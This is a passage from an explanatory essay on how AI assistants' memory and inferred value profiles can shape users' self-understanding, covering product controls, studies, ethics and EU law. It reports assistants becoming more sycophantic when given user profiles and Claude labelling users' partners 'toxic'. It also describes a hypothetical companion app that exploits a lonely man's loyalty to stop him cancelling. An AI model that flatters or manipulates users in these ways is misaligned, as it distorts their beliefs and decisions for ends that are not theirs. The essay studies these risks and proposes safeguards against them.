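The entries in both studies came from ChatGPT's older list of saved notes. In April 2025, OpenAI added the background process that draws on past chats, and in June 2026 it introduced a much more capable version. OpenAI gives the example of a note about a planned trip to Singapore, which ChatGPT changes to the past tense once the trip is over. This should help with out-of-date entries about events, but it will be harder to update an entry about a fear of failure, which has no end date.

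OpenAI judges the new memory by whether it carries useful facts forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current. A memory could do well on all three and still contain a description the user would reject. Some users preferred the old list because they could control it exactly. One of them wrote in the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* that they had used it as a "lightweight configuration layer".

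The table summarises the controls that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe for personal accounts.

| Assistant | What the user can see | How to correct it | How to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary and some of the sources behind a reply, either of which may be incomplete | Type a correction into the summary, or tell ChatGPT in a chat | Remove it from memory and from every chat, file and connected app that contains it |
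| Claude | Every stored topic | Edit the topic, or tell Claude in a chat | Delete the topic, since deleting the chat it came from doesn't remove it |
| Gemini | A memory summary and past chats | Manage the summary, or give Gemini instructions | Delete the chats and disconnect any app that contains the information |

ChatGPT also has a "Don't mention this again" option, which makes it refer to something less often but leaves the source in place. A user who chooses this option for the line about independence may stop seeing the line without having corrected anything.

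It also matters whether a conclusion and the evidence for it are deleted together. Claude's entries can outlast the chats they came from, so a user who has deleted those chats may no longer be able to check the basis for an entry saying she values independence. OpenAI warns that if someone turns memory off and later on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain. So if the woman in our example deletes the line but keeps the chats with her three questions about freelancing, ChatGPT might draw the same conclusion again.

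People can probably judge an entry best when it is new, because they still remember what they meant. Claude shows a notice each time it saves something on a sensitive topic, if the user has allowed it to store such topics. Zaman and Hoque tried ChatGPT's older memory themselves and found that its "memory updated" notice didn't always appear.

### What a memory page leaves out

An assistant's stored memory doesn't show everything the model infers about a user, and the model can infer things about her even when that memory is empty. TalkTuner, the 2024 dashboard by Chen and colleagues described earlier, estimated attributes such as a user's age from the model's activations during a single conversation, although the model had no stored memory of the user.

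Correcting the page may not remove such information either. Suppose a user deletes the entry about her fear of failure, then writes an anxious message asking for help with an interview. The model no longer reads the entry, but it still reads the message, and its activations may contain much the same information as before. TalkTuner let people change the model's estimate of them directly, whereas the controls in the table change text and settings.

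This comparison is limited because researchers still dispute what such probes detect, and TalkTuner didn't estimate values. A user can check what an assistant has written about her, but nobody can yet reliably list what the model infers as she types.

### What people make of a summary

Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Wrapped*, built a report on chatbot use similar to Spotify Wrapped, the music service's yearly summary of each user's listening. Eighty-two American adults uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude histories from 2025, a total of 48,495 conversations. Each person got a report on their main topics, their communication style, and "red flags" and "green flags" in how they used AI.

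Participants called the report "accurate" and said they felt "seen". Some were surprised by how much they had disclosed. They also wanted tools to help them change their behaviour or set up their AI better. So people may treat a profile as a reason to change, as well as a description to accept or reject. Fang and colleagues don't report how many participants reacted in each way or whether anyone changed.

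The design of the report makes these reactions hard to interpret. The researchers instructed GPT-5 to be "witty, slightly ruthless, and deeply observant", a style that suits an entertaining report but may also make a guess sound perceptive. Everyone received three red flags and three green ones, however they used AI. The paper reports that the analysis flagged 73% of participants for relying too much on AI to manage their emotional and professional lives, but a person with no serious problems would also have received three red flags. GPT-5 saw only the users' side of the conversations, and only the first 400 characters of longer messages.

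Forer's experiment showed that people accept generic personality sketches as accurate descriptions of themselves, so a participant's rating of "accurate" is weak evidence without a comparison. Fang and colleagues could have provided one by giving some participants a report based on someone else's chats. Participants' surprise about what they had disclosed is more informative, because they could check the report against messages they had sent. They may have learned something true about their habits even if the flags were unreliable.

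### When memory makes an assistant more agreeable

An assistant with a profile of its user can also tell her what she wants to hear. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether this happens with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for everyday questions, sending it an average of 90 messages each.

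The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had decided the poster was in the wrong. Each story ended with a question like "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?" The models answered with no context, with a student's chats, or with a short memory profile made from those chats. GPT-4o labeled an answer sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong.

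| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the student's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

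Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user in less than a third of cases without a memory profile and in about three quarters with one. For three of the models, the profile had a much bigger effect than the chats it summarised. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Llama and Gemini also became more agreeable after unrelated artificial conversations, so some of the effect has nothing to do with the user.

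The researchers created the memory profiles with their own prompts, so the figures may not apply to the memory in commercial products. Newer models have since replaced all five. GPT-5.1, the most recent of the five, showed no significant change, which suggests that a model can have a profile of its user without becoming more sycophantic.

In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how close the explanations came to their own political views. Giving a model the student's chats made no significant difference by itself. The explanations moved roughly a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views on a four-point scale, but only when the model had correctly inferred those views. Accuracy therefore has a drawback, since it makes a model better able to repeat a user's opinions to her.

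The same could happen with values. If ChatGPT has correctly inferred that a woman values independence, it may describe freelancing mainly in terms of freedom and assure her that she is right to want it. She may then care more about independence, or become more certain that she values it, and say so in later chats. Jain and colleagues didn't measure whether the students' views changed, but the worry is reasonable because Rathje and colleagues found in experiments that agreeable chatbots made people more extreme and more certain in their political views.

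### Handing over value judgements

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentic to her values, or her actions don't fit those values. It uses "values" in Schwartz's sense.

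A transcript doesn't show what a user really values, so the researchers measured the potential for disempowerment instead. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each relevant conversation on a four-level scale. For value judgements, the levels were roughly as follows.

| Level | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | Claude offers several perspectives and helps the user clarify her own values |
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for Claude's opinion but makes up her own mind |
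| Moderate | The user regularly lets Claude decide what is right ("tell me if I'm a good person") |
| Severe | The user systematically hands over moral judgement ("I only trust your ethical guidance") |

Severe cases were rare, at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions that don't fit the person's values, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software.

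These rates depend on the model's ratings, which the researchers checked against human ones. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. On a four-level scale this is a lenient test, since two people choosing levels at random would come that close 62.5% of the time. The test would also count a model rating of moderate as agreeing with a human rating of mild, although that difference decides whether a conversation is included in the 8%.

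In a typical case, a user described a conflict with her partner and asked "am I wrong" or "is this manipulation". Claude called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and advised her to leave, without asking what mattered to her in a relationship. Users asked for these judgements themselves and rarely disputed them. Most of the judgements were about other people, and fewer were about the user's own worth.

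A line in a value profile could cause either of two problems that Sharma and colleagues distinguish. "You value independence more than security" is a claim about the user, so if it is false and she believes it, she has a distorted belief about reality. "You're right to put independence first" is a value judgement, which she may adopt even if the profile describes her accurately.

In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. This fits Rathje's finding that people enjoy validation, and it means a company can't use approval ratings to find such conversations. But the ratings come only from users who chose to give one, and a thumbs-up records how someone felt about a reply, often before they had acted on it.

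Sharma and colleagues also looked for cases where the harm had already happened. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that users had acted out of line with their values in 0.018%. Some of these users had sent a message Claude wrote, then returned to say "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case of a distorted value judgement, but they don't conclude that there were none. They could detect a case only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation, and someone who has come to see her partner as Claude described him has no reason to complain.

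Another reason the logs can't show lasting change is that each one covers a single conversation, with no record of what the user valued a month earlier or later. If a user asks Claude whether she owes more to her employer or to herself, and agrees with the answer, she may have adopted a judgement that isn't hers or recognised one she already held. The transcript could be identical in both cases.

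## Ethical arguments about influence, and the safeguards proposed

Friends, teachers and novels change how people see themselves, often for the better, so it isn't necessarily wrong for an AI profile to do so. Critics of AI profiles have to explain what is wrong with this influence in particular, and their explanations differ.

### When influence becomes manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly affects someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by asking herself what had affected her. By contrast, she usually knows when someone is persuading her by offering reasons she can weigh, or coercing her by taking away her other options.

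People are always under some influence, and they can usually notice it and allow for it. If the influence is hidden, they act for reasons they aren't aware of. Susser and colleagues consider this a harm to autonomy even when the decision turns out well, though they accept that a greater benefit may sometimes justify it.

The table applies their definition to the woman who has spent nine years in one job, and to the line "independence matters more to you than security".

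| What happens | Is it manipulation? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT shows her the line, which is a sincere mistake | No. The influence is open, and nobody means to exploit her |
| A company shows her the line late at night, when she is most likely to buy a course on freelancing | Yes, even if the line is true |
| ChatGPT doesn't mention the line, but describes freelancing to her mainly in terms of freedom | The influence is hidden, so it depends on whether anyone intends to exploit her |
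| A company trains its model on users' ratings, and the model learns to describe people as bolder than they are | The influence is hidden and exploits a weakness for flattery, but perhaps nobody intended it |

A sincere but wrong profile isn't manipulation, but it can still be careless, for example if a company knows that its model often guesses from little evidence and lets it state the guesses as facts. A user could complain about this carelessness without accusing the company of manipulation, just as a patient can complain about a careless diagnosis.

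The definition is harder to apply to the last row. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs and judgements, so a company that trains on approval could end up with a flattering model that no employee wanted. Arguably, the company intends this effect once it learns of it and carries on. Until then, the definition excludes a case that looks very much like manipulation to the user.

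Some philosophers object that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, because an obvious guilt trip can be manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that most such cases are failed attempts to hide something, and that people who know about an influence can take it into account. The reply seems too optimistic for beliefs about oneself. Lee Ross's participants still judged themselves partly by their invented test scores after the researchers admitted inventing them.

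The definition is more useful for comparing designs. Susser and colleagues don't count nutrition labels as manipulative, because labels openly help people make informed decisions. They are more suspicious of a cafeteria that puts the healthy food at eye level. A memory page with links to the user's messages is like the label, while a memory that quietly changes the assistant's advice is more like the cafeteria.

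### Finding out who one is, and deciding it

Openness doesn't resolve every objection. A person who reads an honest profile might gradually stop asking herself what she wants, because she can look it up.

*Track Thyself?* (Leuenberger, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of self-knowledge to explain what a user would lose. Impersonal self-knowledge consists of facts a person learns about herself much as anyone else could learn them. In Leuenberger's example, Mira assumes she dislikes hiking, then goes on a hike and discovers that she loves it. Critical self-knowledge comes from deciding what one has reason to believe or want, which Moran calls avowal. Relational self-knowledge is about how others see a person and what they will let her do.

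Technology mostly provides the first kind, and Leuenberger argues that it can get in the way of the second. People can't inspect the algorithm behind a result. The result is often a probability, and it is hard to embrace or reject being *likely* to be outgoing. Some categories, such as people who buy novelty sweaters, are so strange that people don't know what to do with them. Accumulating measurements also make identity seem like something people can only discover, not decide.

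Leuenberger was writing about fitness trackers, genetic tests, brain-reading headsets and advertising profiles. A chatbot avoids some of the problems these raise because it uses ordinary words and the user can ask for its reasons, though the reasons it gives may not be what produced the conclusion. But ordinary words also make a profile harder to dismiss. "You value independence" sounds like something an old friend would say, while an advertising label such as "novelty-sweater buyer" is easy to shrug off.

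Leuenberger also provides many of the opposing arguments. An accurate profile can reveal self-deception or something a person has simply missed. Someone who learns that she searches for holiday deals almost obsessively may realise that she needs a break. The father who accepts every evening meeting while saying that his family comes first is a stronger example. If an assistant kept its inference from him out of respect for his autonomy, he would go on making the same choice every week without recognising that he was making it.

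Treating a fact about oneself as settled can support self-control. Leuenberger cites the philosopher Neil Levy, who argues that people with an addiction may do better to accept the addiction as a fact than to keep reconsidering it, because each time they reconsider it, they reopen the question of whether to relapse. Moran's gambler, who used his record as an excuse for gambling, could also use it as a reason to stay out of casinos.

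The philosopher Shannon Vallor has a broader worry, that people who depend on AI systems for self-knowledge risk becoming "captive like Narcissus", unwilling to leave behind what they see (quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The AI Mirror*). In a New Humanist interview (2024) about her book, also titled *The AI Mirror*, she describes these systems as "mathematical mirrors of our minds". The mirrors can reflect only the past, because they are made from data about it. *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror* (2025) considers this emphasis on time the book's decisive move.

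Vallor's mirror metaphor describes AI as reflecting humanity as a whole, whereas a value profile also reflects the individual user. The profile is based on the user's own chats and, where these contain no evidence, on what the model has learned about people in general. Both sources can make it harder for a user to change. For example, her chats may describe someone who has stayed in one job for nine years, and she may read that description in the week she is thinking of leaving. The general material is worse in one respect, because she can't tell which lines would describe almost anybody.

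But every source of self-knowledge looks backward, including diaries, siblings and past questionnaires. People often look at their past because they want to stop repeating it. In the study by Yun and colleagues, P14 read an AI's imitation of him, noticed that he kept starting sentences with filler words, and resolved to stop. Vallor doesn't reject such uses. *Shannon Vallor’s The AI Mirror* quotes her as saying that the essential thing is not to "mistake those patterns for destiny". Her objection therefore applies most to a profile that presents its statements as permanent truths about the user, and much less to one that presents them as records from a particular date.

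A system could also let the user decide what counts as accurate. Greene and Shmueli (2020), in *Beyond Our Behavior*, propose that personalisation should aim for "narrative accuracy", the subjective fit between a person's story about herself and the data a system takes in and puts out. This gives great weight to her authority, but it would also mean judging the father's profile by his own story about putting his family first.

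*Technology, Personal Information, and Identity*, another paper by Leuenberger, suggests a limit. It draws on the idea that a person can tell several stories about the same life, provided they don't contradict basic facts she shares with other people. A man can't reasonably trust all his old text messages except the ones that show him being unhelpful. By this standard, the father can decide what his two years of evening meetings mean, as long as he accepts that they happened.

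### Who supplies the words

A person needs concepts in order to dispute a description of herself. Milano and Prunkl worry in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* that profiling makes such concepts harder to develop. Hermeneutical injustice is the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for the wrong people suffer when prejudice in how society is organised leaves a gap in its shared concepts, and that gap stops them from making sense of an important part of their experience.

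Fricker's example is Carmita Wood, who was sexually harassed before anyone had a name for it. She could not fully understand what had happened or explain it to others. She came to understand it after talking to Lin Farley, whose students at Cornell University had been discussing similar experiences in a seminar. The group coined the term "sexual harassment" because its members had somewhere to compare their experiences.

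Milano and Prunkl argue that personalised systems take away places where people can compare what they are shown. If a website shows someone only adverts for low-paid jobs, she can't tell that other people are seeing better ones, so she has no reason to suspect unfair treatment. They call this isolation epistemic fragmentation.

Value profiles could create the same problem. Yun and colleagues found that the AI tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and to underestimate tradition. A user who sees tradition near the bottom of her chart will probably think she has learned something about herself. If she could put her chart next to 50 others, she might notice the same pattern in all of them and conclude that it came from the model. (The pattern might differ for people unlike the study's few young participants.)

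The AI also blurred distinctions that mattered to participants. It gave P10 the highest possible rating for wanting never to be shamed because she had written "as if I'm embarrassed to exist". She had given herself a 3 and explained that she didn't care much what other people thought of her. P12 pointed out that the AI had confused the shame he felt towards himself with a fear of public humiliation. Both could explain the difference, but someone who had never separated the two kinds of shame might have accepted the high score.

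It is doubtful whether this amounts to hermeneutical injustice. A mistaken score for shame isn't a gap in society's concepts, and Milano and Prunkl also argue that the harm falls more heavily on marginalised groups. It is unknown whether value profiles are less accurate for such groups. In a Facebook study of personality rather than values, Peters and Matz found larger errors for men and older people, a pattern that marginalisation alone doesn't easily explain.

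Chatbots can also give people words for their experiences. A woman in Carmita Wood's position could now describe to a chatbot what happened to her and learn the term "sexual harassment" within seconds. Researchers can also pool users' profiles, much as the women in Farley's seminar pooled their experiences of harassment. Dash and colleagues combined 2,050 memory entries from the histories of 80 users and could see patterns that no user could have found in their own entries alone.

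### Weaponized empathy

These objections all weaken if the profile is accurate and the user knows about it. Yun and colleagues describe a danger that grows as profiles improve. They use "weaponized empathy" to mean replies that sound caring and understanding but serve to steer people or extract information from them. A system that replies this way can have a perfectly accurate profile of a person's values and still work against their welfare.

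In a hypothetical case, a lonely man who values loyalty above almost everything else tries to cancel his subscription to a companion app. The companion says that it had thought he was someone who didn't abandon his friends. This persuades him to stay only because the app's profile of his values is accurate. A less accurate system might have appealed to his love of adventure, and he would have cancelled.

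So far this is a warning rather than a finding. Yun and colleagues had no hidden aims for their chatbot, and the idea came partly from worst cases people imagined in the interviews. Of the 20 participants, 14 hadn't felt uneasy about seeing an AI analyse their chats, but 17 were concerned about companies building value profiles. Thirteen believed an AI could understand human values, and seven believed it could have them. Someone who believes only the first has no reason to assume that an AI that understands her also cares about her.

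One objection is that people influence each other constantly, often using what they know about one another. Yun and colleagues answer that human motives, such as status and affection, are familiar and that people have evolved to detect them through faces and tone of voice. With a chatbot, people have only text to go on, and the system's aims are hidden in its training. The system also has no reputation or feelings at stake.

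Part of this answer is weak, because people aren't good at detecting lies even face to face. A large 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo put their average accuracy at about 54%, when guessing would give 50%. Human swindlers can also deceive people by letter, where there are no facial expressions to read, and a chatbot's maker has a reputation even though the chatbot has none. The part about training is stronger. A user can slowly learn what a new friend is after, but can't reliably find out what a company has trained its model to do by chatting with it, however long they talk.

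### What differs from a friend or a therapist

A good therapist might tell the father the same thing the assistant inferred from his calendar. Therapists can also do harm this way, as Hacking's account of multiple personality suggests. Therapy is still allowed despite this risk, under rules about confidentiality, training and the exploitation of clients. If AI profiles deserve more suspicion than therapists do, some relevant difference must justify it, and people have suggested several.

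Scale is the easiest to establish, because hundreds of millions of people use these assistants. A shift of one point out of 100, like the one in Li's experiment, would hardly matter to one person but could slightly change how a whole population sees itself. Scale also lets a company correct a mistake for everyone at once.

There is less evidence for the argument about uniformity, which is that everyone who uses the same model may get the same mistakes. The low scores for tradition in Yun's study are a small example. By contrast, a woman's sister may be too generous and her colleagues may know her only at work, but they make different mistakes, so she can compare their views of her.

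Therapists and chatbot companies both have a financial reason to keep clients, but a company can measure which replies keep millions of people coming back and adjust its model accordingly. Studies of sycophancy support the worry about this incentive, since people enjoy validation and trust those who offer it. None of the studies in the earlier sections showed a company shaping value profiles for profit.

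ChatGPT can share some history with a user, since it may have read more of her writing than any of her friends have, but it has never spent time with her in person. *Technology, Personal Information, and Identity* points out that a man whose friend calls him introverted can ask why, or think back to how he behaved with that friend. If a technology company gives him the same label, he may not know which data it used.

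The same paper describes advantages to the lack of a shared past. Nobody needs to feel guilty about rejecting a machine's opinion, and a machine can support someone when other people won't. One man used a health tracker to record his physical reactions, such as a rise in heart rate, to small racist slights. The readings supported his account against people who denied that the slights had any effect, and settled some of his own doubts.

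A user can also argue with a chatbot, which should help her keep her self-view, since Swann and Hill's students kept theirs when they could answer back. But a sycophantic assistant may give in to any objection, so winning the argument wouldn't be good evidence that she was right.

Companies could hide profiles from users to avoid influencing them, but the profiles would still affect the assistant's advice. Leuenberger argues that people have an interest in knowing even an inaccurate profile if it shapes what others offer them. A job-matching algorithm may wrongly predict that a woman would make a poor mechanic, but knowing about the prediction helps her understand why she never sees adverts for the job.

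Showing people a profile won't be enough if they ignore it, so safeguards have to work for users who don't think they need them. *Social Media Profiling Continues to Partake in the Development of Formalistic Self-Concepts* (Engelmann et al., 2022) surveyed 368 people about how social media platforms describe their users. Participants wanted more transparency and said they would correct wrong descriptions, but showed no clear motivation to manage them. They also didn't strongly believe profiling could shape how they saw themselves. They may be right, but most people who missed every switched photograph in Johansson and Hall's experiment were also confident that they would notice one.

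### Making people think first

Yun and colleagues recommend adding "mental friction" to AI explanations so that people evaluate a claim before accepting it. They suggest, for example, asking the user for her own view before showing her the AI's assessment.

The idea comes from an experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, published in 2021 as *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion straight away with an explanation. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait for the suggestion, or click to see it.

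People who had to make their own decision first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or click to see it accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who were simply shown an explanation, though they still accepted some. They also liked these designs less, and gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced overreliance most. A company that chose its design by user satisfaction would therefore probably drop the safeguard. The designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than people who are less inclined to reflect.

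*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), a later study, found a further problem. Nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They may have become more attached to their answers after committing to them.

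A safeguard must do more than reduce agreement, as an example with invented numbers shows. A user reads 20 lines about herself, ten true and ten false.

| Design | True lines she accepts | False lines she accepts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| A safeguard that makes her more stubborn | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| A safeguard that makes her more discerning | 9 | 4 | 5 |

Both safeguards protect her from some false lines, but with the first she also loses two true ones and is no better at telling true lines from false ones. The study of radiologists looks more like the second row than the third. It is hard to tell which row applies to values, because researchers can check an X-ray reading or a carbohydrate count against a correct answer but have no such answer for what matters to someone.

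Recording the user's answer before showing her the profile is still worthwhile. If she later says that security was never very important to her, she can check her original answer. It would be even better if she could mark a question as one she had never considered, so that she didn't end up defending a rating she gave in haste.

### Evidence, doubt and dates

Yun and colleagues also propose giving reasons against an inference as well as for it, with links to the messages behind both. For the woman in our example, the profile would list her three questions about freelancing next to her questions about pensions.

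Si, Goyal and colleagues tested something similar in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023) by asking 80 people to judge factual claims. Explanations from a language model made people faster, but when an explanation was wrong, they tended to believe it. Showing them one explanation of why the claim might be true and another of why it might be false reduced this overreliance. But people who saw both explanations did no better overall than people who used search results.

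With a profile, the same model would usually choose the evidence for and against each claim. It could pick three strong messages suggesting that a user values independence and three weak ones suggesting otherwise, and the result would look balanced. It would be fairer to show the user a random sample of her messages about work, or to let her search for counterexamples. P8, a participant in Yun's study, worried about AI mirrors turning into echo chambers and wanted to see more perspectives, like those of the study's random and opposite personas.

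Stating uncertainty seems to be a simpler safeguard. In *I'm Not Sure, But...* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with an AI search tool. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

A statement of confidence helps only if it is well founded. The screen showing the rating of 6 for avoiding shame also displayed "AI Confidence: 95%", although the user had rated herself 3. One example can't show how reliable the confidence figures were overall, but a precise percentage may make a mistake more persuasive. Leuenberger's point about probabilities also applies, because few people know what to do with an 80% chance of valuing tradition. "You have never mentioned this, so I'm guessing" would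 be easier to understand. The AI's rating scale also needs an option for "no evidence".

Letting entries expire would address the danger, described by Yun and colleagues, of treating temporary states as permanent traits. Their example is P16, who chatted with the AI while stressed about exams. An entry from that month could still describe her as anxious years later. They suggest that the system ask users what has changed since last time and present values as something that develops.

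No experiment described here has tested expiry, and it isn't obvious how long an entry should last. An entry about exam nerves might expire after a month, but a religious user would find it tiresome to explain her faith every year. After a year, an assistant could ask the user whether the line about independence still seems right, preferably before showing it to her again. If it deleted the line instead, it might infer it again from her old chats.

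The last proposal is to separate description from advice. Yun and colleagues want systems to distinguish supportive content from content that suggests what to do, and to let users look at the reasoning to judge the intention behind it. A system would then show "You have asked about freelancing three times" separately from "you should consider leaving your job", so a user could accept the observation and still question the advice.

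The separation is hard to maintain in a real conversation. If the woman is deciding whether to resign, "you value independence more than security" is practically a recommendation. The assistant could make the separation clearer by adding that someone with these values might still stay, for instance because of a mortgage. It is unclear whether this would help people decide for themselves. Yun and colleagues also accept that friction of any kind won't suit every use. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, for example, doesn't want to examine her values first.

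### What developers tell their models

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells the model to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to influence them only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. It also includes a test that fits Susser's definition well: if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. The document warns that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

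Under the constitution, Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". It should look for the goals behind a request without assuming too much about what a person "really" wants, and ask if the request is truly ambiguous. A value profile makes it more tempting to interpret requests too liberally. For example, if the profile lists independence, an assistant may interpret a complaint about a manager as a wish to resign.

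The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec have a section called "Don't have an agenda", which forbids the model to steer users towards ends of its own. The section counts selective emphasis and the omission of relevant viewpoints as steering, so a model that lists the questions about freelancing but leaves out the ones about pensions could break the rule without saying anything false. The Model Spec also tells models not to flatter users, and to address what users imply without overstepping.

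These rules address most of the objections to influence in a conversation, but they describe how the companies want models to behave, which may differ from how the models do behave. In conversations from the month before Anthropic published the constitution, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude sometimes called a user's partner "toxic" without asking what the user wanted from a relationship. The rules also apply more to the model's conduct than to the company's. Even when a model follows them, the company can decide which inferences to store, how long to keep them and who else may use them.

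### Rights over an inference

In the European Union, users also have legal rights against the company. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people see the personal data an organisation holds about them and have inaccurate data corrected. Whether these rights help with a value profile depends on how the law treats opinions and guesses.

In the leading case, Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, had failed an exam and asked to see his script. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts. A note in an AI's profile that a user values independence would almost certainly be personal data too, so the user could ask for a copy.

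Correcting a line in the user's profile is harder. The Court said that an exam candidate can't use the GDPR to correct his wrong answers afterwards, because accuracy depends on what the data are for, and wrong answers accurately show what he knew on the day. A company could likewise argue that the line accurately records what its model inferred. The user could reply that the line is meant to describe her so that the assistant can help, and that a false description fails to do this. The ruling doesn't settle which purpose counts for a value profile. The GDPR also lets people complete data with their own statement, so she could at least ask the company to record that she disagrees.

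Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that the law gives people little protection against inferences about them. They cited a 2014 judgment in which the European Court of Justice held that the legal analysis of a residence application wasn't itself the applicant's personal data, and the Court's view that data protection law isn't meant to check whether decisions are correct. They proposed a new right covering high-risk inferences, those that invade privacy or damage a reputation and are hard to verify. A company would have to explain in advance why its data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why it needs the inference and how reliable its method is. The person could then challenge the result.

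Many lines in a value profile are hard to verify, so a sensitive one would be a good candidate for this right. With that right, P1 could have asked why it was acceptable to judge how much he cared about wealth by a cheap kebab.

In 2022 the Court ruled that information which indirectly reveals something sensitive, such as a person's sexual orientation, gets the GDPR's stronger protection for sensitive data. The same reasoning should cover an inference about religion, and perhaps a high score for tradition if it reveals someone's faith. In February 2025, in a case about a woman who was refused a cheap phone contract after an automated credit check, the Court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data. But this right covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot's remark.

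A March 2025 ruling comes closer to self-understanding. Hungary had registered a transgender refugee as female, and he asked the authorities to correct the entry. The Court held that they had to correct inaccurate data about a person's gender identity and couldn't demand proof of surgery. The case concerned an official register, not a company's guess, but it shows that European law can require an institution to change its record of who someone is.

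These rights work best for written profiles. A model's computations while it processes a message may leave no record that a user could request. The rights also don't help people who don't know that a profile exists. Yun and colleagues point out that when participants P8 and P14 talked about her mother's politics and his roommate's habits, respectively, the system also learned about people who had not agreed to take part.

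### The ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions hold. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

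The Act mentions effects as well as aims, so it may cover some cases that Susser's definition misses, such as a model that learned to exploit people without anyone planning it. In other respects the ban is narrow. A wrong profile made in good faith isn't a manipulative technique. A user who only starts to see herself as more independent hasn't made a decision. If she cancels a pension plan because of her profile, she would have to show that the technique caused her choice and that the harm was significant.

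The companion app that appeals to a man's loyalty might well escape the Article 5 ban if he loses only another month's subscription. The ban would be much more likely to apply if the app used the same appeal to get his savings. Another part of Article 5 protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. It doesn't list loneliness, fear of failure or a strong sense of loyalty, which are the kinds of weakness a good value profile would reveal.
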